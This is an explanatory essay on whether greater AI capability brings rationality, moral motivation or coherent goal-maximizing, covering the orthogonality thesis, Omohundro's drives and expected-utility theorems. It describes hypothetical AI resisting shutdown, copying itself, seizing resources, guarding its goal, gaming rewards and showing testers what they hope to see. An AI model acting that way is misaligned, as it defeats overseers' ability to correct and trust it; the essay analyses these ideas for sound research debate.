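# Does greater capability bring rationality and good judgment? An assumption on both sides of the AI risk debate

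## What is being assumed, and what do the words mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) use his remark to introduce the modern debate in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. That debate is largely about Good's condition, including what goals such a system would have and how consistently it would pursue them.

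Optimists often reason like this:

1. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any person.
2. The more capable a system is, the more rational it is.
3. A sufficiently rational system would see what is worth doing, and do it.
4. So a superintelligence would act well.

Pessimists often reason like this:

1. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any person.
2. The more capable a system is, the more rational it is.
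3. A sufficiently rational system chooses as if it were maximizing one fixed scale of value.
4. So a superintelligence would be a coherent maximizer of some goal.

Few people on either side state the argument this baldly, but versions of both inferences are in print. Armstrong argued against the optimistic inference in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and at the top of an online draft with the same title he put that inference informally: "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". The pessimistic inference appears in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On their account, a mind that works well divides into a set of predictions and a direction in which it steers events, "plus some inefficiencies". They rely here on a theorem about consistent choice.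 A coherent maximizer could still have a harmless goal, so pessimists argue for danger by adding that the goal could be almost anything, and that power and resources help with most goals.

The first two lines are the same in both arguments, but "rational" means something different in each. The optimist's third line requires rationality to extend to the choice of ends, while the pessimist's requires only consistency and skill in choosing means. The two sides therefore share the wording more than the claim, and either could be right about its own version while the other is wrong.

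### Five things that "smart" runs together

Whether someone is smart can depend on which sense of the word is meant, as a case from Bernard Madoff's fraud shows. In *Fooled by Ponzi (and Madoff)*, the psychologist Stephen Greenspan describes losing a good part of his retirement savings to the fraud just after publishing a book on gullibility. Greenspan admits that he knew little about finance, but the man who sold him the investment was a professional financial adviser. The adviser said he had put all of his own substantial assets into the same fund, then refinanced his house and put that money in too. Greenspan counts him among the financially knowledgeable people who overlooked the warning signs.

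He was clearly *capable*, in the sense of performing well across tasks, whatever their purpose. He could explain a fund, win a client's trust and, for years, deliver what looked like good results. Tests of AI systems mostly measure capability in this sense.

*Intelligence*, when psychologists speak of people, means what IQ tests measure, together with the general factor behind them, known as *g*: people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Greenspan gives no IQ score for the adviser, and a high one would not have settled much. As Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, point out, critics of IQ tests usually complain that the tests omit empathy, morality or motivation, which quietly concedes that they cover thinking. Stanovich and West deny even that. The items on standard tests look nothing like measures of decision making, so whether high scorers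 also decide well is something researchers have to find out. (They have, and the answer is "only partly".)

*Epistemic rationality* is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. People fail at it when they ignore base rates or favour their own side in weighing evidence. The adviser believed the fund's returns were real although Madoff kept his method secret. Greenspan thinks the lie was hard to spot, partly because Madoff promised modest, steady gains rather than the fortune a cruder swindler would have promised. He blames himself more for dismissing a financially savvy friend's warning as knee-jerk cynicism.

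*Instrumental rationality* is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Decision theorists make this exact with expected utility. For each action, take every possible outcome, multiply its value to the agent (its utility) by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as always picking the action with the highest total on one fixed scale of U. The right choice can depend heavily on that scale, as an invented example shows. Suppose an investor thinks a fund has a 95% chance of returning 10% and a 5% chance of losing everything, while safe bonds return 3%. If only the expected amount of money matters, the fund is better, at 1.045 times the stake against 1.03 for the bonds. But suppose the investor wants a secure retirement and puts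 ruin at 0, the bond outcome at 100 and the fund's good outcome at 102. The fund then scores 96.9 and the bonds 100. The beliefs are the same in both cases but the right choice changes, so nobody can call the bet instrumentally irrational without knowing what the investor wanted. If the adviser wanted security and had any doubt about the fund, staking his house on it was a bad choice of means, whether or not his beliefs were reasonable. Greenspan himself says the big mistake was investing every last dollar.

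*Good judgment* is choosing sensibly in open, uncertain situations, including which goals to pursue and when to stop. The adviser already had plenty of money, and with good judgment he might have asked whether he needed more. That is a question about ends, and calculating expected utility would not by itself lead him to ask it. Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a small child. The adult may see that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it and let the child win, whereas a chess program would keep trying to checkmate.

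### How much follows from Bostrom's definition

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chose this narrow meaning deliberately. One of his illustrations comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his preference and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

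This definition alone makes part of the pessimistic inference true. If intelligence is skill at matching means to ends, a more intelligent agent is more instrumentally rational, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The definition yields a skilled planner, but it takes further argument to get from there to a maximizer with one fixed scale of value. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. He also sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. In the standard argument for doing so, a clever bookmaker offers the agent a series of bets that each look attractive to it but together guarantee a loss. An agent who never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or who declines to bet, loses little by staying somewhat inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing its beliefs.

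Definitions can favour the optimists just as easily. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and included "general wisdom" among the fields. Bostrom again counted wisdom as a part of intelligence in an essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). A machine that met the 1997 definition would therefore be wise by definition. This doesn't contradict the 2012 argument, since an author may define a word differently for different purposes. But a reader who reads the 1997 definition into the 2012 argument, or the reverse, will mistake a stipulation for a proof.

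Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. In their reading, the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the claim that it could have any goal relies on *instrumental* intelligence. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI able to outmanoeuvre humanity would have to resemble the general, and they question why such an AI would never think about its own goals.

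The question is fair, but the example is weaker than it looks. The general gives up the battle in order to win the war, so she changes only a subgoal and keeps her final goal, the thing she wants for its own sake. Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals all the time. The example would challenge his view only if the general asked whether the war was worth winning. People do sometimes ask that, which is why the optimists' case is appealing.

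We cannot tell from a definition whether the systems companies build will be agents of Bostrom's kind. Armstrong notes that if engineers wrote an explicit utility function for a machine to maximize, its goal would be whatever they wrote. But many designs do not work that way. His examples are neural networks (the kind of system behind today's AI models), genetic algorithms and human beings.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related argument against Yudkowsky and Soares that training produces a prediction engine, while people design the framework that turns its predictions into actions. The If Anyone Builds It supplement contains the reply that very good prediction itself requires steering. For example, a physicist halfway through building an apparatus may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. The Reason article responds that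 a weather model that cannot run experiments will forecast less accurately than one that can, but neither controls the weather. That seems right about pure predictors, but it settles less about a predictor inside a framework built for pursuing tasks, because the two together do steer, whoever designed them. Whether the combination steers consistently towards one thing is an empirical question.

AI researchers also have no agreed definition of a rational agent to measure such systems against, according to the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023). Perfect rationality means maximizing expected utility with every action, which is unachievable in most environments. Weaker standards include settling for a good-enough option and doing as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also warn that a language model can look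 irrational because a test scores it on something other than what its training rewarded. Any real "maximizer" will only approximate perfect rationality, so the pessimists have to claim that capable systems come close enough for us to predict their behavior by treating them as maximizers.

### What the orthogonality thesis covers

The best-known claim in this area is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi for ever. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for very complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also excludes goals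 so complex that consulting them would cripple the agent.

This thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong narrows it further, to the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal *can exist*, and thinks it is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

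The thesis is also not a claim about coherence, although discussions of AI risk often conflate the two. It concerns how intelligence and final goals can be combined, so it assumes that the agent has final goals. Armstrong's working test for having a goal is that the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, which already requires a fair amount of consistency. The pessimistic inference is supposed to establish that capable systems pass that test, so orthogonality cannot be a reason for believing it. Someone could accept the thesis in full and still expect advanced AI to be a mix of conflicting tendencies.

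"Coherent" has two meanings in research on AI models. *Preference coherence* is the degree to which choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. An adviser who prefers bonds to a fund, the fund to cash, and cash to bonds has little preference coherence. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. An adviser who values the same fund ten times and gets ten scattered figures has high error-incoherence. An adviser can be just as wrong with no error-incoherence by overvaluing the fund by the same amount every time.

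### Guarantee or tendency?

Both inferences can be read as universal or probabilistic claims. The universal claim is that every sufficiently capable system is wise, or that every one is a coherent maximizer. The probabilistic claim is only that capability makes either trait more likely.

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, so a single brilliant person ruined by a fraud he could have seen through shows that intelligence does not guarantee good financial judgment. His case does not show whether intelligent people fall for frauds more or less often than others, because that would require counting the people who looked at Madoff's fund and walked away. The useful evidence for the probabilistic claim is a correlation across many cases. Psychologists speak of a *dissociation* when two abilities vary partly or wholly independently, so intelligence and rational choice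 could dissociate and still have a weak positive correlation. That correlation would refute the claim that intelligence guarantees rational choice, but it would support the claim that more intelligent people tend to choose more rationally.

Orthogonality, if true, rules out the view that any superintelligence must be good, but it is compatible with most of them being good. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for arguing only that a superintelligence could fail to be good and then proceeding as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are hardly related, a much stronger claim that would need its own evidence. The pessimistic inference also comes in stronger and weaker versions. Bostrom gives up the strictest universal version by conceding that a superintelligence might fall short of full instrumental rationality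 in some domains, which leaves a claim about how closely, and how often, capable systems approximate a maximizer.

The two sides do not need equally strong claims. Someone who would switch on a superintelligence because it is bound to be wise needs something close to a guarantee, while someone urging caution needs only a probability of bad judgment that is too high to ignore. That probability also depends on the population being considered. A correlation between capability and good judgment in human adults applies to machines only if whatever links the two in people also operates in AI systems, which companies train in ways quite different from how people learn.

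## Why do optimists expect a superintelligence to act well?

Many people assume that whatever links intelligence to goodness in humans also links them in machines. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine experiments with 3,895 participants, most of them British. They registered their plans publicly before collecting the data. In the main experiments, participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the character was likely to be.

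In one experiment, 695 people learned that experts had rated a character, called either Tom or OmegaAI, as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected the highly intelligent character to be more moral than the unintelligent one, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. The difference in intelligence accounted for roughly 11% of the variation in their morality ratings. In another experiment, with 739 people, a scientific breakthrough suddenly raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants then rated the character as more moral, and the increase was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

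Myers and Everett went on to separate two meanings of "moral". *Moral competence* is knowing what people consider wrong, predicting when an action will have bad results, and being able to justify a choice. *Moral motivation* is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the character has. On that definition, there is no obvious reason to expect a more intelligent character to care about different things.

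Participants still expected greater intelligence to come with greater motivation. Among 353 people, the character's intelligence accounted for about 50% of the variation in ratings of competence and 16% in ratings of motivation. In a before-and-after version with 362 people, boosting OmegaAI's intelligence raised its motivation ratings with an effect size of 1.07, meaning the average rise was about as large as the typical spread in individual rises. The effect size for Tom was 0.56. In a final experiment, 365 people were asked directly how the boost would change each trait, and they said it would increase both competence and motivation.

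Some of this may be because the comparison started with an AI of very low intelligence, which can hardly be motivated to do anything. Participants may have been crediting the superhuman version with more motives of every kind, while the scales covered only good ones. The ratings of danger partly fit this explanation. In the last experiment, people expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, although the results on danger varied a good deal between experiments.

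The experiments show how tempting people find the optimistic inference, but they don't test whether it is correct. Myers and Everett accept that the more capable of today's commercial models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to companies' safety training. So the public may be roughly right about current products for the wrong reason. Scientists and philosophers have offered better reasons for optimism, though we should ask whether each one supports expecting moral motivation or only competence.

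### "It would not misunderstand us"

In many stories about dangerous AI, a machine takes an instruction too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a climate control system, tasked with restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, that decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects that such stories give a system superhuman intelligence without basic common sense. Human intelligence, she argues, seems to be tightly integrated with emotions, desires, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world. She sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that "pure rationality" could exist without these.

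In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls AI disaster scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to rewire human brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". One of his examples is an AI that floods a town because its task was to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker thinks a truly intelligent system would balance its goals, because the ability to satisfy conflicting goals is "not an add-on to intelligence that engineers might forget to install".

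But an agent can only balance goals that it has. Suppose the dam controller scores outcomes like this:

U = −(error in the water level) − w × (number of people drowned)

A more intelligent controller will forecast both quantities more accurately, but its intelligence does not raise w. It may also know that a flood would horrify the engineers. If they left w at zero, though, drownings do not affect the score, so the controller has no conflict to resolve and floods the town anyway.

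Pinker himself supplies the premise for this reply. Earlier in the same essay, he writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is arguing against the fear that AI will want to dominate us. Human reasoning comes with a drive to outdo rivals, he says, because natural selection is competitive, and machines need not share that history. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence brings a lust for power, but it works equally well against the view that intelligence brings concern for the people below the dam.

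Pinker's argument is stronger for systems that people instruct in ordinary language. If training has given a system the goal of doing what its user *means*, then a better understanding of the user will improve its behavior, and nobody has to remember to set w. The remaining worry is whether training produced that goal or one that only looks similar in tests. Testing helps less with this than Pinker suggests. It will expose a system that misunderstands its instructions, but a system that can predict what the testers hope to see has a reason to show it to them, whatever its goal.

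Mitchell's argument has a different weakness because it relies on how abilities fit together in people. Her own paper describes how computers mastered chess and Go while still struggling with perception and movement that a one-year-old manages easily. So abilities that arrive together in a person can arrive separately in a machine, and common sense and decent desires might too. If a machine did acquire every human trait, it would presumably get our ambition and spite along with our common sense. Mitchell does not claim otherwise. She mainly argues that people are overconfident about what future AI will be like, and this criticism applies to optimists too.

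### "Knowledge makes people better"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a brilliant machine with a worthless goal is possible, but thinks others are too quick to expect one. He argues that anyone who takes the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide can no longer regard education and enlightenment as ways of making people better. One of his examples is the conduct of scientists under Nazism. Very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most of the outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Aaronson mentions another, Pascual Jordan, and describes most of the professors who did become Nazis as mediocrities resentful of their better colleagues. The philosopher Leonard Dung answers this general line of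 argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), and discusses Aaronson's example in a short online summary with the same title.

This is suggestive evidence at best. Many of the researchers who left were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime had dismissed or threatened them, so they did not need unusual moral insight to see that they should go. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics and were committed Nazis. People may also judge a professor second-rate partly because of his politics, which would make the pattern impossible to refute.

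The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed a mechanism that would make the link more than a historical accident. In Dung's summary, learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and the cognitive deficits of psychopaths are one sign of this. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent would by default become sensitive to moral considerations too, and nobody could easily remove that sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung grants that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would still undermine the case for expecting disaster.

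Dung concedes that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals and allows moral reasoning to improve with intelligence to any degree. Suppose that a system's only final goal is to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's well-known example, and that it works out that this is morally indefensible. It could change its goal, but whether it has a motive to do so depends on what it wants now. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would almost certainly make fewer of them, so it keeps the goal. Dung compares this with wanting your football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other side, which would be bad for your team, so wanting your team to win gives you a reason to keep wanting it.

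One objection is that people do reconsider their final goals, and sometimes change them. Dung replies that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to accept as a general account of human motivation, because people have starved themselves for a political cause, and it seems strained to describe the cause as a means to food or air. He argues more convincingly that humans and AI systems are very different, and that training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals do respond to reasoning.

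This also suggests a different explanation of how knowledge influenced the scientists who opposed Hitler. They presumably cared about other people already, and because they understood the regime, they knew what that concern required. If education improves people by informing concerns they already have, Aaronson would be right about education, but it would not follow that learning creates concern in people who had none.

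Railton's proposal is harder to dismiss if it is about how goals form. A finished paperclip maximizer has a reason to protect its goal, but a system halfway through training may not have a settled goal yet. Dung recognizes that opponents of the thesis should focus on this point. To undermine the thesis, he says, they would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without having particular final goals.

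Dung sees some evidence against the idea that competence limits goals in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that its designers define. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including silly ones. Game-playing programs often find a way to earn points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles forever. These programs show that a system can be skilled at pursuing a pointless goal, but they were not generally intelligent systems that understood the point of the game and ignored it. Dung leaves open whether every reward could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If some could not, competence would put some limits on goals.

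### "Moral truths would motivate anyone who knew them"

Another argument aims to close the gap between competence and motivation altogether. It is at least as old as Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong. Applied to AI, it goes:

1. There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. (Philosophers call this moral realism.)
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
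3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism.)
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the combination of claims this argument depends on the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but does not rule it out.

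Each premise has respectable support on its own. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposing view. The share who hold both realism and internalism could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 41%, and would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the share below 27%.

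The second premise requires more than intelligence in the ordinary sense. Optimists sometimes compare moral truths with mathematical ones, which a superintelligence would surely know. But a false belief about arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction, whereas an agent that values only paperclips need not contradict itself. Thinking harder could make its outlook more orderly without bringing it closer to ours. Realists can answer that reflection sometimes lets us see that a preference is foolish, as most people do with Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. That may be true, but those people already care about pain on every day of the week, so we can't infer from their reaction what an agent with entirely different starting points would see.

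Dung's main replies concern the third premise. Many internalists hold only a weaker version of it, that moral judgments motivate people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. An optimist could insist that it would at least be practically rational, but "rational" would then have to include responding to moral reasons, and the dispute is about whether great capability brings that kind of rationality. On many internalist views, other motives can also outweigh moral motivation, so someone may feel motivated to keep a promise and still break it.

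Dung then grants the strong version for the sake of argument and says that it still does not help. He gives the example of an *amoralist*, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Their claim is about what counts as a moral judgment, so it does not predict that learning enough ethics will cause someone to behave well.

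Likewise, strong internalism allows that a superintelligence could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

An optimist might say that a machine without genuine moral judgments lacks moral knowledge, and so is not superintelligent. Dung's account of the amoralist suggests that if the amoralist's moral judgments are not genuine, the reason has to do with their failure to motivate, not a lack of intellect. A machine like this could still predict every human verdict and outplan every human opponent, so refusing to call it superintelligent would not make anyone safer.

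Even if all three premises hold, the result might not be good for us. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom considered in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality tells us to maximize pleasure, whoever or whatever feels it. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into something that produces it better. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximize pleasure. Dung also allows that human extinction could turn out to be morally best, as do Müller and Cannon. Someone who wants a guarantee of human survival therefore has to assume something about what morality requires, as well as that it exists.

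### "A mind that broad would question its goals"

Müller and Cannon base their doubt on a different observation, that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. They therefore need not claim that moral knowledge always motivates those who have it.

Müller and Cannon pose a dilemma about general and instrumental intelligence. An ordinary chess program has only the instrumental kind. It may be unbeatable, but it cannot consider anything beyond the board, so it is no threat to humanity. Writers on AI risk imagine a threatening version that works out that more computing power would improve its play, that it needs a secure electricity supply and that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon take this reasoning about the world outside chess to be a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a program that can reason this far would not also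 consider whether winning at chess is worth all this.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary Go program, "AlphaGo+++". On the standard account, it can think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it cannot think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

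Häggström answers that "arrive at" could mean either "consider" or "accept". A superintelligence could certainly consider whether some things matter more than Go, since people can. Whether it would accept the thought depends on whether the thought is true by its own standard. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, so a clever program will reject the idea.

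Häggström treats goal revision in the same way. Suppose that something prompts a paperclip maximizer to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a worthier goal. It still wants paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it nearly always keeps the goal it has. He gives an exception in which a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the stronger AI's goal. The maximizer then rewrites its own goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

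So Müller and Cannon's line can be drawn in a principled way, between thoughts that help the agent reach its final goal and thoughts that would replace that goal. A chess program that takes its electricity supply into account is considering much more than the game, but it has not crossed that line. This distinction works only for an agent that has a stable final goal and judges everything by it, including proposals to change the goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer could not outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents with such stable final goals are possible, and the moral realism argument, if sound, would undermine that assumption.

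People are intelligent but much less fixed in their goals than a paperclip maximizer. Häggström attributes our habit of trying out new aims in life to confusion about what we want, and he leaves open whether we have final goals at all. He thinks the paperclip maximizer simply knows what it wants, rather like a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, and he doesn't regard its rigidity as stupidity.

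If advanced AI systems are as unsure of their goals as we are, reflection could change what they pursue, as Müller and Cannon expect. The change would not necessarily be for the better. Häggström observes that the same uncertainty makes people vulnerable to the social pressures around them. He also relays Armstrong's suggestion to picture an AI's goal as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There could also be a limited number of places where it could settle, some good for us and some not, and the AI's starting goal would determine which one it reaches.

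## Why do pessimists expect a coherent maximizer, and do the theorems support them?

An AI that starts out as unsure of its goals as people are might not stay that way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals, turn them into a utility function and protect that function from change. He argued that they will also tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

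Omohundro often illustrated the drives with a chess robot. In a conference talk posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful enough robot whose only goal was chess would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would resist being unplugged even without a fear of death, because almost any other future is better by its own standard than one in which it plays no more chess.

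The prediction assumes that the robot maximizes something. Many AI systems of the time had no explicit utility function, but Omohundro argued that they would come to act as if they had one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources.

### The money pump

The adviser from earlier prefers bonds to a fund, the fund to cash, and cash to bonds. Suppose he will pay $1 for any swap to something he prefers. He starts with bonds and pays $1 to exchange them for cash, another $1 to exchange the cash for the fund, and a third to exchange the fund for bonds. He now has the bonds he started with but is $3 poorer, and a dealer could repeat the same trades with him.

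Nobody deceived the adviser, and he wanted every swap when he made it. But if he cares about money at all, refusing all three would have left him better off by his own standards. No single scale of value U can represent his preferences either, because U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A) would make U(A) greater than itself.

The loss can happen without a dealer. In Omohundro's example, an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it drives in circles and burns fuel. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, explained why he argued from wasted resources. Economists had derived expected utility from axioms, conditions they thought any rational agent should meet. An AI that developed in some complicated way might not meet them, he said, but if breaking them wastes its resources, it has a reason to change.

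Omohundro contrasted this with evolution. He had once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and return every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit, but selection corrects only mistakes that animals get the chance to make. A self-improving AI could search for its weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploited them. He therefore expected the economists' theory to describe AI systems much better than it describes people.

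Humans are an awkward case for Omohundro's argument. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that if AIs could have any motivation a human has, humans should show the same drives. Yet people are not expected-utility maximizers and don't often try to become more rational. A commenter on the paper answers that rationality is only a means, so someone who gives up a little of it for pleasure is no more a counterexample than someone who spends money on a trip to Tahiti. This is a good reply about people who make the trade knowingly, but most people never notice their inconsistencies and could not rewrite their own brains if they did. Omohundro's argument is more persuasive for a system that can easily notice its inconsistencies and rewrite itself.

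### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Yudkowsky extended the argument beyond circular preferences in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here making no trades, does strictly better. Alice could not have lost apples this way if she had traded at one consistent exchange rate.

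He also imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1,000,000 and save one life, while a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves 29 fewer lives than he could have for the same money. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life. He may never think of a number, and may find the idea repellent, but an observer could work out the price from his decisions.

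So far these cases involve no uncertainty. The theorem that brings it in comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between gambles, where a gamble is any list of outcomes with their probabilities, including a single certain outcome. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
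- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

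Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

We can work out utilities for the investor who wanted a secure retirement by setting ruin at 0 and the fund's good outcome at 1. By continuity, he likes some gamble between those two outcomes exactly as much as the bonds. If that gamble has a 98% chance of the good outcome, the bonds have a utility of 0.98. The fund offers him only a 95% chance, so he buys the bonds. The other axioms ensure that utilities found this way are consistent with all of his choices.

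Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem. But it applies only if an agent satisfies the axioms, and it doesn't establish whether any AI will. It also doesn't show that an agent loses money by violating them. To use the theorem to predict how AI will behave, the pessimists need a separate argument that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off.

They defend transitivity with the money pump. To defend independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of u. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9u, so u must be less than 10/9. The second requires 0.45u > 0.5, so u must be more than 10/9, and no value of u fits both preferences.

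To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings and a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you get $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin then lands tails, A is a certain $1 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You are now two cents poorer than if you had left it alone.

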